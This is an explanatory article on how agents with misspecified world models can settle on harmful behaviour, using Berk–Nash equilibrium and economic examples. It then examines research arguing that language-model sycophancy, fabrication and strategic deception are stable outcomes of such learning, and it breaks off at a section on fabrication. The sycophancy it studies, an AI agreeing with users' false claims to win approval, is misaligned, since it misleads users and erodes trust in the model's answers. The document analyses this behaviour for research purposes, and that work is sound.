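# Wrong world models in AI agents: when they sustain harmful behaviour, and whether learning corrects it

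## What it means for an agent to act on a wrong model

An agent's world model is whatever it uses to predict the consequences of its actions. An agent that has acceptable goals and reasons well from its beliefs can still do harm because its world model is wrong. Experience often corrects such errors, but not always, because the agent's actions partly determine what it observes. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in firms, buyers and governments. In 2026, researchers applied the economists' results to language models, the systems trained on text that underlie chatbots and many AI agents.

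The psychologist Daniel Kahneman met an everyday case while teaching flight instructors in the Israeli Air Force. When he told them that praise helps cadets more than criticism does, one experienced instructor disagreed. As The Spectator retells it, cadets usually did worse after this man praised them, whereas a cadet he had screamed at "in general … does better on his next try". His observations may well have been accurate. But an unusually good or bad manoeuvre is partly luck, so the next one will tend to be more ordinary whatever anybody says about it, which statisticians call regression to the mean. The instructor meant well, and flight after flight seemed to confirm that shouting works.

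*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) turns a version of the story into a small model. A student performs twice, and the two scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the instructor's feedback between them has no effect. The instructor wants a high second score, but she loses reputation if she criticises a good performance or praises a bad one, and she loses more the bigger the lie. If she knew that her feedback had no effect, she would give it honestly. Instead she believes that the second score equals the first, plus some effect of her feedback, plus noise, and she tries to learn the effects of praise and criticism.

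Suppose she begins honestly. The performances she criticises average about −0.8 and the ones that follow average 0, so she concludes that criticism adds 0.8 and, by the same reasoning, that praise subtracts 0.8. If the penalty for a lie is, say, twice the first score's distance from average, it now seems worth criticising any performance below 0.8, including many good ones. This changes her data, so when she estimates the effects again from a new batch of students, the threshold moves to 0.87, and then to 0.88, where it stays. She now criticises about four performances in five, and the averages she observes reproduce the estimates that led her to do so.

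### The loop of choice, data and belief

*Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026), a survey chapter, divides the loop into three steps. First, the agent takes the action with the highest expected payoff given its current beliefs. Second, the environment returns a consequence, which is generated by the true process and not by the agent's model of it. Third, the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, multiplying the weight on each candidate model by the probability that model gave to the consequence, then rescaling the weights to sum to one. In this literature, a belief is just this set of weights, so the definition applies to programs as well as people.

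The instructor's theory changed whom she criticised, and therefore the averages from which she learned, whereas an astronomer's theory has no effect on the planets. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same feedback loop in AI systems, where the system's responses are the actions and user feedback or a reward signal is the consequence.

Economists call an agent in this loop rational, meaning only that its action is best by its own beliefs and its own payoff, whatever the merit of either. Esponda and Pouzo point out that their results even cover agents that do not maximise anything, provided that the agents' choices respond to their beliefs in a sufficiently regular way.

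Whether a rational action is also undesirable depends on who is judging. The instructor's habit is bad by her own standard, since dishonest feedback leaves her worse off and brings her no benefit. AI systems are usually judged by someone else's standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts a system as misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. An action can serve the agent's payoff even though its developers never wanted it, and a better world model would then only make the agent better at it. A rough test is whether the agent would stop if it had a correct model and the same payoff. If it would, the model was at fault, and if not, the payoff was.

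The instructor's world model is an equation. In an AI system, the world model may or may not be a separate component that simulates the future. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines the term broadly as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. By that definition, a language model may have an implicit world model, because it learns from text that describes many actions and their results.

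A theorem supports the idea of an implicit model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent performs close enough to the optimum on a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an observer can reconstruct a predictive model of the environment from the agent's choices. The observer offers the agent pairs of incompatible goals and uses its choices between them to infer how probable the relevant events are. The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and chooses without randomness. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes both assumptions.

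However, the theorem allows considerable error. If an agent always performs optimally on goals of up to 51 successive steps, and an action has a given result half the time, the theorem guarantees that the reconstructed probability is within 0.10 of the truth. For a result that occurs one time in a hundred, the guaranteed margin is 0.02, twice the true probability. So a very capable agent may still be badly wrong about rare consequences, including some that matter a great deal.

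### The model class and the best fit

An agent can consider only some of the possible world models. These make up its model class, which is misspecified if it does not contain the true model. The instructor's class is infinite, since it includes every pair of numbers for the effects of praise and criticism. It is still misspecified, because in every one of its models a good first score carries over in full to the second. Esponda and Pouzo note that she could correct her error by adding one parameter, the fraction of the first score that carries over. She would then learn from her data that this fraction is zero and that praise and criticism have no effect.

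Xu and colleagues give a practical sign of misspecification: a model class is misspecified if no model in it can match the consequences of some action. A class can also be misspecified without this sign, because it may have a matching model for each action taken separately but no single model that matches them all. The class they use for sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) is generally of this kind.

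If the truth is missing, something has to determine which of the wrong models the agent ends up with. For a learner that uses Bayes' rule, it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true process Q and a model Q_θ:

KL(Q ‖ Q_θ) = Σ_y Q(y) · ln [ Q(y) / Q_θ(y) ]

This measure takes the logarithm of each outcome y's true probability divided by the probability the model gives it, then averages these logarithms using the true probabilities as weights. The result is zero only when the model gives every outcome its true probability, and infinite when the model gives probability zero to something that does happen. Swapping the truth and the model changes the result, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Where consequences depend on actions, the relevant figure is an average over actions, weighted by how often the agent takes each one, so actions it never takes do not count.

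Under Bayes' rule, each observation multiplies the odds between two models by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to it, so the log odds are a running sum of the log ratios. Over many observations, that sum grows on average by the difference between the two models' divergences per observation, and the model with the larger divergence loses weight exponentially fast.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that a learner whose model class excludes the truth still narrows its belief down to the best-fit models, the ones with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. There may be several of these, and the learner need not settle on any one of them. If the class includes the truth, the truth is the only best-fit model. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended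 the result to classes too rich for any finite list of parameters to describe, so even a very large class doesn't prevent this if it excludes the truth.

Esponda and Pouzo illustrate both outcomes with a fair coin and a learner whose candidates for the probability of heads do not include 0.5. If the candidates are 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, their divergences from the fair coin are 0.144, 0.087, 0.020 and 0.511, so the learner becomes certain of 0.6. If exactly 500 of the first 1,000 tosses come up heads, a learner that began with equal weights will favour 0.6 over its nearest rival, 0.3, at odds of about 10²⁹ to one. Bayes' rule compares the candidates only with one another, so it cannot reject all of them. The error can also be expensive. If this learner is offered a ticket for 55 pence that pays a pound on heads, it will value the ticket at 60 pence, buy it, and lose five pence a toss on average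 for as long as the game lasts.

Now suppose the learner can consider only two probabilities of heads, 0.25 and 0.75, which fit a fair coin equally badly. Each head triples the odds on 0.75 and each tail cuts them to a third, so the odds depend on the number of heads minus the number of tails, which fluctuates without limit in both directions. An excess of ten heads is not unusual after 100 tosses, and if the learner started with even odds, it would put the odds on 0.75 at 59,049 to one. Some time later the learner will be just as sure of 0.25, and it will keep switching between the two however many tosses it sees.

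### Whether the truth is in the class, and whether the agent tests it

The coin learner went wrong because the true value, 0.5, was not on its list. If it had been, the same tosses would have led the learner to the right answer.

But an agent can also fail to discover the truth when its model class contains it. Suppose the instructor has the wider class, which includes the unknown fraction, that criticising carries no penalty for her, and that she starts out expecting praise to do harm. She criticises everyone. She soon learns, correctly, that a first score does not carry over and that criticism has no effect. She learns nothing about praise because she never gives any, and she has no reason to start while she still expects it to do harm. Her predictions about everything she does are correct, and her belief about praise would be corrected if she praised students for enough weeks.

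More experiments would not help the instructor who considers too narrow a class of models. She already praises some students and criticises others, and her error survives any amount of both. Esponda and Pouzo make the same point in general terms. They note that earlier economic work had shown that agents may keep false beliefs because experiments are costly, whereas under misspecification beliefs can stay wrong even if the agent never stops experimenting. The two instructors look much alike from the outside, since both shout too much and can cite experience in their defence. But the other instructor needs to try something new, while this one needs a model that she can't currently consider.

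### Related terms and a short history

Harmful behaviour is self-correcting if the agent's ordinary learning ends it, without outside changes to its rewards, model class or training. Other faults can produce similar behaviour even in an agent that predicts consequences accurately. Reward misspecification means that the training signal rewards something other than what the designers want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which calls this goal misspecification, cites an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Goal misgeneralisation means that the training signal is right, but the agent learns a different goal that matched it during training. The report's example is an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and kept heading there after researchers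 moved the coin.

*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals (2025)* stresses that an agent of this kind remains competent, rather than failing or acting at random. This makes the diagnosis difficult, because an agent that still wanted the coin but wrongly believed that coins always lie in that spot would have set off in the same direction.

The economic study of wrong models began with Kenneth Arrow and Jerry Green, who asked in unpublished work from 1973 when agents with mistaken views of their environment could reach a state where outcomes match their expectations. Two years later, Alan Kirman modelled firms that hold erroneous theories of their environment. According to Esponda and Pouzo, these early efforts did not systematically use the statistics of wrong models, particularly Berk's theorem. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, game theorists developed self-confirming equilibrium,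 in which beliefs need to be right only about what players actually observe, so an instructor who never praises can remain wrong about the effects of praise. Esponda and Pouzo combined the statistics and the game theory in 2016 with Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which an agent's behaviour is optimal under the model that best fits the data that behaviour produces. Their agents never suspect that the whole class of models they consider might be wrong, and economists have since begun to ask which wrong models would survive if agents did. In February 2026, Xu and colleagues, most of them at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, brought the framework to AI safety, arguing that sycophancy, fabrication and strategic deception in language models are stable behaviours of rational agents with misspecified world models rather than passing errors of training.

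## How a wrong model can hold a bad action in place

A Berk–Nash equilibrium is a resting point of learning, like the threshold of 0.88 at which the instructor's criticism settled. An action a* is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if some belief meets two conditions:

1. Under this belief, no other action has a higher expected payoff than a*.
2. The belief puts weight only on best-fit models, the ones that minimise KL(Q(·|a*) ‖ Q_θ(·|a*)), where "|a*" means that only the consequences of a* count.

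The data in the second condition come from a*, so the action and the belief sustain each other. Neither condition requires the belief to be true or the action to be good. Esponda and Pouzo note that the ordinary equilibrium of game theory is a special case. If the model class contains the truth and the data identify it, only the true belief satisfies the second condition.

Their main theorem is that if an agent's actions converge, they converge to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Once the agent has nearly settled on an action, nearly all its data come from that action, so by a version of Berk's theorem its belief narrows to the models that fit those data best. Because the agent always chooses optimally given its belief, and a small change in belief changes expected payoffs only slightly, the action it settles on must be optimal under some belief concentrated on those models. The theorem does not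 show whether the agent's actions will converge, or which equilibrium they will reach if there are several.

### The overconfident worker

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, studied people who overrate themselves while they learn about something else. One of their examples is a worker whose output is

output = (ability + effort) × return + noise

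Suppose his true ability is 1, but he is certain that it is 2 and never reconsiders. The true return is 2, which he has to learn from his output. An effort of a subtracts a²/2 from his payoff, so at the margin an extra unit of effort subtracts a and adds the return. His best effort therefore equals the return, which is 2, whatever his ability.

Suppose he starts there, with a correct belief about the return. He expects an output of (2 + 2) × 2 = 8 but gets 6 on average. He won't blame his ability, so he concludes that the return must be 6/4 = 1.5. He cuts his effort to 1.5, which lowers his output by more than he expected.

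| Effort | Output he expects | Average output he gets | Return he infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 5.25 | 5 | 1.43 |
| 1.43 | 4.90 | 4.86 | 1.417 |
| √2 ≈ 1.414 | 4.83 | 4.83 | 1.414 |

When he exerts effort a, he infers a return of 2(1 + a)/(2 + a). His effort stops changing when the inferred return equals a, at a = √2. At that effort he predicts an average output of (2 + √2) × √2 and gets (1 + √2) × 2, both about 4.83. The table assumes that he keeps each effort for a long time and then judges by his latest results alone. If he pooled all his data, he would move more slowly but reach the same effort.

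He now earns 3.83 a period after subtracting the cost of effort, instead of 4. He thinks going back to an effort of 2 would leave him worse off, with 3.66.

The damage comes from learning and acting together. If his effort had been fixed at 2, he would still have wrongly concluded that the return was 1.5, but the mistake would not have hurt him. Because he can act on what he learns, both his belief and his choice of effort end up worse. Heidhues and colleagues call this self-defeating learning. They proved that it occurs whenever the best action rises with the unknown quantity and does not rise with ability, as long as the agent does not start far below the best action. They compare it to a pattern that management researchers have described, in which a manager disappointed by a subordinate takes more control, the subordinate loses motivation, and the manager concludes that even more control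 is needed.

In this model, people learn worse when their mistakes do more damage. Suppose a government overestimates what its drug policy can achieve, and the outcome is the government's ability plus the underlying condition of the population, minus a loss for any mismatch between the policy and that condition. If each unit of mismatch lowers the outcome by about half a unit, the government's error about the condition ends up at about twice its overconfidence. If each unit lowers the outcome by nine-tenths, the error grows to about ten times its overconfidence. The government is explaining away both its original disappointment and the losses from its own bad policy, and those losses are larger when each unit of mismatch does more damage.

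Underconfidence is much less dangerous. A government that underrates itself gets better results than it expected, concludes that conditions are better than they are, and adjusts its policy too far. The adjustment causes a loss, which makes the government less optimistic about conditions. With a loss of nine-tenths per unit, its error settles at only about half its underconfidence.

Overconfidence can also be harmless. If a team's output depends on the worker's effort and on the total ability of the team, a worker who overrates himself will underrate his colleagues by the same amount. He still estimates the total correctly, so he chooses the right effort.

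Some evidence suggests that real people behave like the worker. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* reports that overconfident participants formed increasingly mistaken beliefs, and that letting them experiment and gather new information was sometimes counterproductive.

### Hidden and visible misfit

When the worker's effort reaches √2, both his average output and the spread around it match what he expects. Heidhues and colleagues proved that, even with unlimited data, an agent in this position will pass a statistical test that compares its prediction errors with the true noise. This is hidden misfit, in which a wrong model correctly predicts everything the agent sees as long as the agent keeps acting the same way.

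An agent can fail to notice that its model is wrong even if it doesn't overrate itself. Esponda and Pouzo describe a buyer who makes take-it-or-leave-it offers for goods of unknown quality. She knows how likely sellers are to accept each price, but she overlooks that sellers with better goods hold out for more. If sellers' own valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and every item is worth 60 more to her than to its seller, her best price is 60. The items she gets at that price are worth 90 to her on average. She assumes that the average would be the same at any price, and concludes that 45 would be a better offer. At 45 the items she gets are worth only 82.5 on average, so she lowers her offer again, and eventually settles at 40. The items she buys at 40 are worth 80 on average, as she expects, so she never finds out that a higher price would have brought her better goods.

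In visible misfit, by contrast, the agent's own data contradict its model, but no other model in its class fits them better. The flight instructor, for example, gets the averages right but also believes that among the students she praises, those with higher first scores will do better the second time. A simple plot of her records would show that they don't. The learner who was sure that a fair coin comes up heads 60 per cent of the time is a plainer case. Neither learner reacts to the contradiction, but an outside observer could, and so could a learner able to revise its model class.

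An experiment can reveal that a model is wrong without correcting the error. Suppose the worker agrees to alternate between efforts of 1 and 2. His average outputs are 4 and 6, and no single value of the return makes (2 + effort) × return equal to both. The best fit is a return of 1.44, which predicts 4.32 and 5.76. He now has clear evidence that his model is wrong. But if he still doesn't question his belief about his ability, the experiment only moves his estimate of the return from 1.41 to 1.44, when the true value is 2.

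### How firmly an equilibrium holds

An action can be a Berk–Nash equilibrium and still not last, because the definition requires only that some belief justify the action, and the agent may not hold that belief for long. If several models fit equally well but make different predictions about the action's results, the agent will keep switching between them, like the learner who could consider only coins that land heads 25 or 75 per cent of the time. In *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2020) showed that an agent with finitely many actions and outcomes can settle on an action only if the action remains justifiable as the agent's beliefs change in this way.

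They also found that an equilibrium holds firmly when, and only when, its action is the single best choice under every belief over that action's best-fit models. An agent whose initial belief is close enough to those models will then probably settle on the action for good, and this probability approaches one as the initial belief gets closer to them. Bad luck may lead the agent to try other actions a few times, but each time it returns, the new data push its belief back to where it was. If the agent also thinks that its actions have no effect on outcomes, it has some chance of settling on the action from any initial belief that gives weight to every model in its class.

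These results hold however much the agent cares about the future. A patient agent will give up immediate reward to experiment only if it expects to learn something useful, and in such an equilibrium it expects to learn nothing that would change its choice. However, patience can sometimes keep an agent from settling on an action. Esponda and Pouzo cite a model in which short-sighted agents settle but agents who plan ahead never do, because they always see some benefit in another experiment.

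Learning can end badly even when a model is only slightly wrong. Esponda and Pouzo illustrate this with an example based on work by Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii. A woman wants to know whether her ability is low or high, and each period she either succeeds or fails. Suppose a unit of effort adds 0.2 to her chance of success if her ability is low and 0.6 if it is high. With no effort, she would succeed 31 per cent of the time, but she believes she would succeed 30 per cent of the time. Effort is useful to her only as a test of her ability, so she puts in less as she becomes surer of the answer.

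Suppose her ability is low and she has almost realised it, so her effort has fallen to 0.01. She will succeed 31.2 per cent of the time. Her low-ability model predicts 30.2 per cent and her high-ability model 30.6, so the results count in favour of high ability. This drives her away from the correct belief whenever she gets close to it. If she instead becomes nearly sure that her ability is high, the same effect keeps her there. Even a smaller error about the base rate would have the same result, because her effort would eventually become so small that the error outweighed the effect of her ability.

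### A price that never settles

A wrong model can also prevent an agent from settling on an action. The economist Yaw Nyarko gave the classic example in 1991. In Esponda and Pouzo's version, a monopolist with no costs can charge either 2 or 10. On average she sells 34 units at a price of 2, earning 68, and 2 units at a price of 10, earning 20, so she should always charge 2. She believes that sales equal α − β × price, with α between 33 and 40 and β between 3 and 3.5. The values that match the true averages are α = 42 and β = 4, both outside her ranges.

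If she always charged 2, the only model in her class that predicts sales of 34 at that price would have α = 40 and β = 3. That model also predicts sales of 10 at the high price, for a revenue of 100, so she would switch to 10. If she always charged 10, every model that fitted her sales of 2 would predict sales of at least 26 at the low price. That would bring in more than 50, well above the 20 she was getting, so she would switch back. Neither price is an equilibrium on its own, so by the convergence theorem her price never settles.

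The share of periods in which she charges each price does settle. The definition of Berk–Nash equilibrium extends to mixtures of actions, and requires each action in the mixture to be optimal under a belief that best fits the data from the whole mixture. In the only mixture that qualifies here, she charges the high price in one period out of 36. The best-fit model then has α = 40 and β = 10/3, and predicts revenue of about 66.7 from either price.

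In *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) developed a way to prove results of this kind. They noticed that in the long run an agent's belief depends only on how often it has taken each action, so they could study these frequencies and largely ignore the belief. For the monopolist, the frequency of the high price converges to 1/36 from any starting point. They also found examples in which even the frequencies never converge.

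The monopolist loses only about 2 per cent of her possible revenue. The error in her model is also visible, since she expects to sell almost seven units whenever she charges 10, but sells two. Even so, she keeps charging 10 in one period in 36, which could be far too often if the action were dangerous rather than merely unprofitable.

### Ruling actions out

It is often hard to work out whether an agent's behaviour will converge. Esponda and Pouzo (2025), in *Berk-Nash Rationalizability*, offer a test that does not depend on the answer. It starts with every available action and removes the ones that the agent could not justify in the long run:

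1. Consider every possible mixture of the remaining actions, and find the models that best fit the data each mixture would produce.
2. Keep an action if it is optimal under some belief over the best-fit models for one of these mixtures, and remove it otherwise.
3. Repeat with the actions that are left. Fewer actions can produce fewer kinds of data, so there may now be more to remove.

The actions that survive every round are called Berk–Nash rationalizable. Esponda and Pouzo proved that, with probability one, every action the agent takes infinitely often is one of these. If only one action survives, the agent's behaviour must converge to it.

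Suppose the overconfident worker can choose any effort from 0 to 4. If he made no effort, he would infer a return of 1, and if he always made an effort of 4, he would infer 1.67. Any mixture of efforts gives an estimate between these two. Since he matches his effort to his estimate, the first round eliminates every effort outside the range 1 to 1.67, including the ideal effort of 2. The second round leaves 1.33 to 1.45, the third leaves 1.40 to 1.42, and only √2 is never eliminated. He will therefore end up at an effort of √2 whatever he first believes about the return, as long as he doesn't rule out any possible value.

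In the monopolist's case the procedure removes neither the low price nor the high one, because data from each price justify charging the other.

An action that survives may still not persist, because the agent may never collect the data that would justify it, or may soon stop collecting them. Suppose the cost of an extra unit of effort climbs steeply, levels off for a while and then climbs again, so that the worker has equilibria at efforts of 1, 3 and 5. Every effort from 1 to 5 then survives, because the results of some effort in that range would justify it. But a worker who starts a little below 3 will drift down to 1, and one who starts a little above 3 will drift up to 5, so efforts of 2 and 4 do not last even though they survive every round.

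If a harmful action does not survive the test, an agent that learns as the theory assumes will eventually stop taking it, although the theorem sets no limit on how long this may take. If the action survives, the agent may keep taking it or may stop within a week, so the test can rule out persistence but cannot establish it. Xu and colleagues, who apply the procedure to language models, use it to rule out persistence when they argue that a system is guaranteed to be safe only if all its surviving actions are acceptable. But they also list a surviving action as the formal counterpart of a persistent AI behaviour, which the theorem does not support.

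### When actions change the future

In every example so far, the agent faces the same decision each period. Most AI agents do not, because their actions affect the situation they face next. The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. An agent's behaviour then determines which states it visits as well as which actions it tries, so it can misjudge whole groups of states that it rarely visits.

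Esponda and Pouzo extended their definition to these problems in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015). In equilibrium, the agent's rule for choosing actions must be optimal under its model, and the model must best fit the transitions the agent sees in the long run while following that rule. They also defined a stricter version for behaviour that is robust to experimentation.

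These equilibria do not always exist. *On Existence of Berk-Nash Equilibria in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2022) extends the existence results to settings with infinitely many states and actions, but it also gives an example with no equilibrium. In that example, the true process never settles into a stable pattern, so the agent has no long-run data to fit a model to.

In *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning*, Ghosh (2024) derived an upper limit on an agent's long-run loss from having the wrong model class. The loss need not be large, because the agent can still be right about the feature of its environment that it needs to know. In one of Ghosh's examples, a forecaster has the wrong model of the random shocks to a process but still learns correctly how strongly each value depends on the one before.

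Zhu and Han (2026) study how to compute these equilibria in *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria*. One difficulty is that an optimal agent may switch actions abruptly after a tiny change in its model. They smooth out these switches by having the agent choose actions more often the better it expects them to do, instead of always choosing the one it expects to do best. Their algorithm tries out candidate models, drops the implausible ones and searches more finely among the rest. In their simulations, it converged to the best-fit model. If the true model is not among the candidates, however, a more efficient search only makes the agent reach a wrong model sooner.

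Zhu and Han also prove that an equilibrium exists if there are finitely many states and actions and some other conditions hold. One of these conditions is that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, whatever rule it follows. This is reasonable for a thermostat, but it excludes irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a database.

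## The argument that sycophancy, fabrication and deception are such cases

Xu and colleagues argue that language models flatter users, make up facts and deceive for the same reason that the instructor kept shouting. In their abstract they call such failures "structural necessities". They base their argument on two small mathematical models, one for sycophancy and fabrication and one for deception. They also compared the predictions of both with the behaviour of six families of language models.

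### An agent that sees honesty and agreement as opposites

Developers usually train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People, or a second program trained on their judgements, rate the chatbot's answers, and the chatbot learns to give the kinds of answers that win approval. In the sycophancy model, a user makes a false claim, for example that the earth is flat, and the agent either agrees or corrects the user. The agent's only goal is approval, which it wins with probability p_S if it agrees and p_H if it corrects the user.

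The agent has to learn both probabilities, but its model assumes that they add up to one. If agreement wins approval with probability θ, honesty must win approval with probability 1 − θ. So the agent can learn which of the two users prefer, but its model rules out the possibility that they usually approve of both, or of neither. Xu and colleagues use this assumption to represent an agent that confuses being agreeable with being right. They say they chose it because it is simple and representative, and accept that a wrong model of human preferences could take many other forms.

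The assumption makes the agent's learning easy to work out. In each of its models, agreement wins approval with probability θ, and honesty fails to win approval with the same probability θ. The agent therefore treats approval of agreement and disapproval of honesty alike, as signs that agreement pays. It treats the other two results, disapproval of agreement and approval of honesty, as signs that honesty pays. Its best-fit model is the one in which θ equals the share of signs that favour agreement. If the agent agrees in a fraction α of its answers, that share is in the long run

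θ* = α · p_S + (1 − α) · (1 − p_H)

The agent prefers to agree if θ* is above 0.5 and to be honest if it is below.

If p_S is above 0.5 and p_H is below it, both answers produce mostly signs in favour of agreement, so the agent ends up agreeing however it began. If p_H is above 0.5 and p_S is below it, the agent ends up honest for the same reason. If both are above 0.5, each answer produces mostly signs in its own favour, and the agent can settle on either. If both are below 0.5, each answer produces mostly signs against itself, and the agent keeps switching.

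| Approval rates | Agent that assumes they add up to one | Agent that knows both rates |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement above 0.5, honesty below | Always agrees | Always agrees |
| Honesty above 0.5, agreement below | Always honest | Always honest |
| Both above 0.5 | Settles on either | Gives the answer with the higher rate |
| Both below 0.5 | Alternates | Gives the answer with the higher rate |

An agent that knows both rates is honest whenever honesty wins approval more often than agreement does, which is true of half of all possible pairs of rates. The agent that assumes the two rates add up to one is certain to be honest in only a quarter of the pairs. Xu and colleagues conclude that rewarding honesty more than sycophancy is not enough, and that sycophancy must also fail more often than it succeeds.

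### How the agent gets stuck

Suppose agreement wins approval 60 per cent of the time and honesty 90 per cent. An agent that always agrees learns that θ is 0.6, which is correct for agreement, but it wrongly concludes that honesty would win approval only 40 per cent of the time. Nothing it sees contradicts this, so its misfit is hidden, and it gets a third less approval than it would by being honest.

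Occasional honesty does not correct the agent's belief. If the agent gives 1,000 answers and is honest in 100 of them, it will collect about 540 approvals of agreement and 10 disapprovals of honesty. Together these are 550 signs in favour of agreement out of 1,000, so its belief is 0.55 and it still prefers to agree. The error is now detectable, because the agent expects 45 of its 100 honest answers to win approval and 90 do. But the agent has only one number to adjust, and the 900 agreeing answers affect that number more than the 100 honest ones. It comes to prefer honesty only if more than 20 per cent of its answers are honest.

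A theorem of Esponda and colleagues about self-reinforcing beliefs implies that an agent in this situation eventually settles on one answer for good. Its initial belief and luck determine which one. Suppose the agent starts with equal weight on every value of θ, always gives the answer it expects to do better, and tosses a coin when it has no preference. At these approval rates, it has about a 17 per cent chance of settling on agreement. If its initial belief favours agreement by the equivalent of five signs, the chance rises to 89 per cent. Xu and colleagues think that earlier training gives language models such a leaning.

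Learning methods with built-in experimentation can fail too. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, studied Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a model at random, with probabilities that match its belief, and acts as if that model were true. In their setting, the agent has two actions and two candidate models. If each model recommends the action whose results favour it, the agent eventually becomes certain of one model, which can be the one that recommends the worse action. The agent experiments less as it becomes more certain, so it stops exploring before it can correct the mistake. Their two other cases also have parallels in the sycophancy model. If one model fits better whatever the agent does, the agent comes to believe it, and if each model recommends the action whose results favour the other, the agent never settles on either model.

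Suppose agreement wins approval 20 per cent of the time and honesty 40 per cent. An agent that always agreed would expect honesty to win approval 80 per cent of the time, and an agent that was always honest would expect agreement to win it 60 per cent of the time, so each would switch. As with the monopolist's prices, there is an equilibrium in a mixture of the two actions, although Xu and colleagues describe this as a cycle without one. In that equilibrium the agent agrees a quarter of the time, and its actual share of agreeing answers converges to this level. An agent that knew both rates would always be honest.

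Approval rates also vary from one question to another. Xu and colleagues allow for this by applying their theorem to each prompt separately, as if the agent learned nothing from one prompt about the next. The result can differ if the agent applies a single belief to every prompt. Suppose half of its users make false claims about facts, and approve of agreement 20 per cent of the time and of honesty 90 per cent. The other half show it their bad poems, and approve of praise 90 per cent of the time and of honesty 20 per cent. With separate beliefs, the agent would correct the facts and praise the poems. With a single belief, agreement (including praise) and honesty would each average 55 per cent approval, so the agent may settle on agreeing with everybody, even though users who make false claims disapprove of agreement 80 per cent of the time.

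### Where the threshold of 0.5 comes from

The threshold of 0.5 comes from the agent's assumption that the two rates add up to one. If the agent assumed they add up to 1.5, the threshold would be 0.75. An agent that always agreed, and won approval 60 per cent of the time, would then expect honesty to win approval 90 per cent of the time and would switch at once. Developers therefore have no reason to aim for an approval rate above or below 0.5 unless they know that their system assumes the rates add up to one.

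An agent that learned the two rates separately could also get stuck, like the instructor who never praised, if it started out expecting little from honesty. Xu and colleagues don't include this agent in their comparison, because the agent they call correctly specified already knows both rates. Some of the difference they attribute to a wrong model class therefore comes from what that agent already knows. The wrong class does add resistance to evidence. Being honest in one answer out of ten would eventually correct the agent that learns the rates separately, but not the one that assumes they add up to one.

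In one common situation, the assumption is simply true. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) describes standard RLHF as asking annotators which of two responses is better. If one of the two is the agreeing answer, the other is the honest one and the annotator has to choose, then one wins exactly when the other loses, and the probabilities must add up to one. The usual mathematical description of such choices, the Bradley–Terry model, has the same property. It gives each answer a score r and sets

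P(honest answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_S − r_H))

where r_S is the score of the agreeing answer and r_H that of the honest one. Exchanging the two scores gives the probability that the agreeing answer wins, and the two probabilities sum to one.

In that case the agent's model class contains the truth. Since 1 − p_H equals p_S, the formula for θ* gives p_S whatever the agent does, so the agent learns the right value and agrees only if annotators prefer agreement. The two rates cannot both be above 0.5 or both below it, so the agent neither gets stuck on the less popular answer nor alternates between answers.

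Xu and colleagues define the feedback as a label, "preferred" or "not preferred", but don't say what the answer is compared with. Their more striking results hold only if both answers can do well, as when each gets a separate thumbs up or down or is compared with some third answer. Suppose annotators compare each answer with an evasive one, and the agreeing answer wins 60 per cent of the time and the honest answer 90 per cent. Those are odds of 1.5 to one and nine to one, so under the Bradley–Terry model the honest answer would beat the agreeing one at odds of six to one, or 86 per cent of the time. The agent may therefore get stuck on flattery if these annotators compare each answer with the evasive one, but will learn to be honest if they compare the two directly.

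The observation that motivates the model also poses a problem for it. Xu and colleagues point out that human feedback often favours agreement over honesty, so that p_S is greater than p_H. Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). But whenever p_S is greater than p_H, an agent with accurate estimates of both rates agrees every time, so correcting its world model would not make it honest. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains the behaviour without any error in the agent's world model. Annotators' bias towards agreement enters the reward that the system learns from their choices, and training on that reward strengthens the bias.

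The wrong model can make an otherwise honest agent sycophantic only if honesty wins approval more often than agreement (p_H > p_S) and both rates are on the same side of 0.5, which is true of a quarter of all possible pairs. In another quarter, where p_S > p_H and both rates are again on the same side of 0.5, the wrong model can keep an agent honest that would otherwise be sycophantic. For example, if agreement wins approval 90 per cent of the time and honesty 60 per cent, an agent that knows this will always agree. An agent that starts out honest and assumes the rates add up to one will expect agreement to win approval only 40 per cent of the time, so it will remain honest.

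### Fabricated answers

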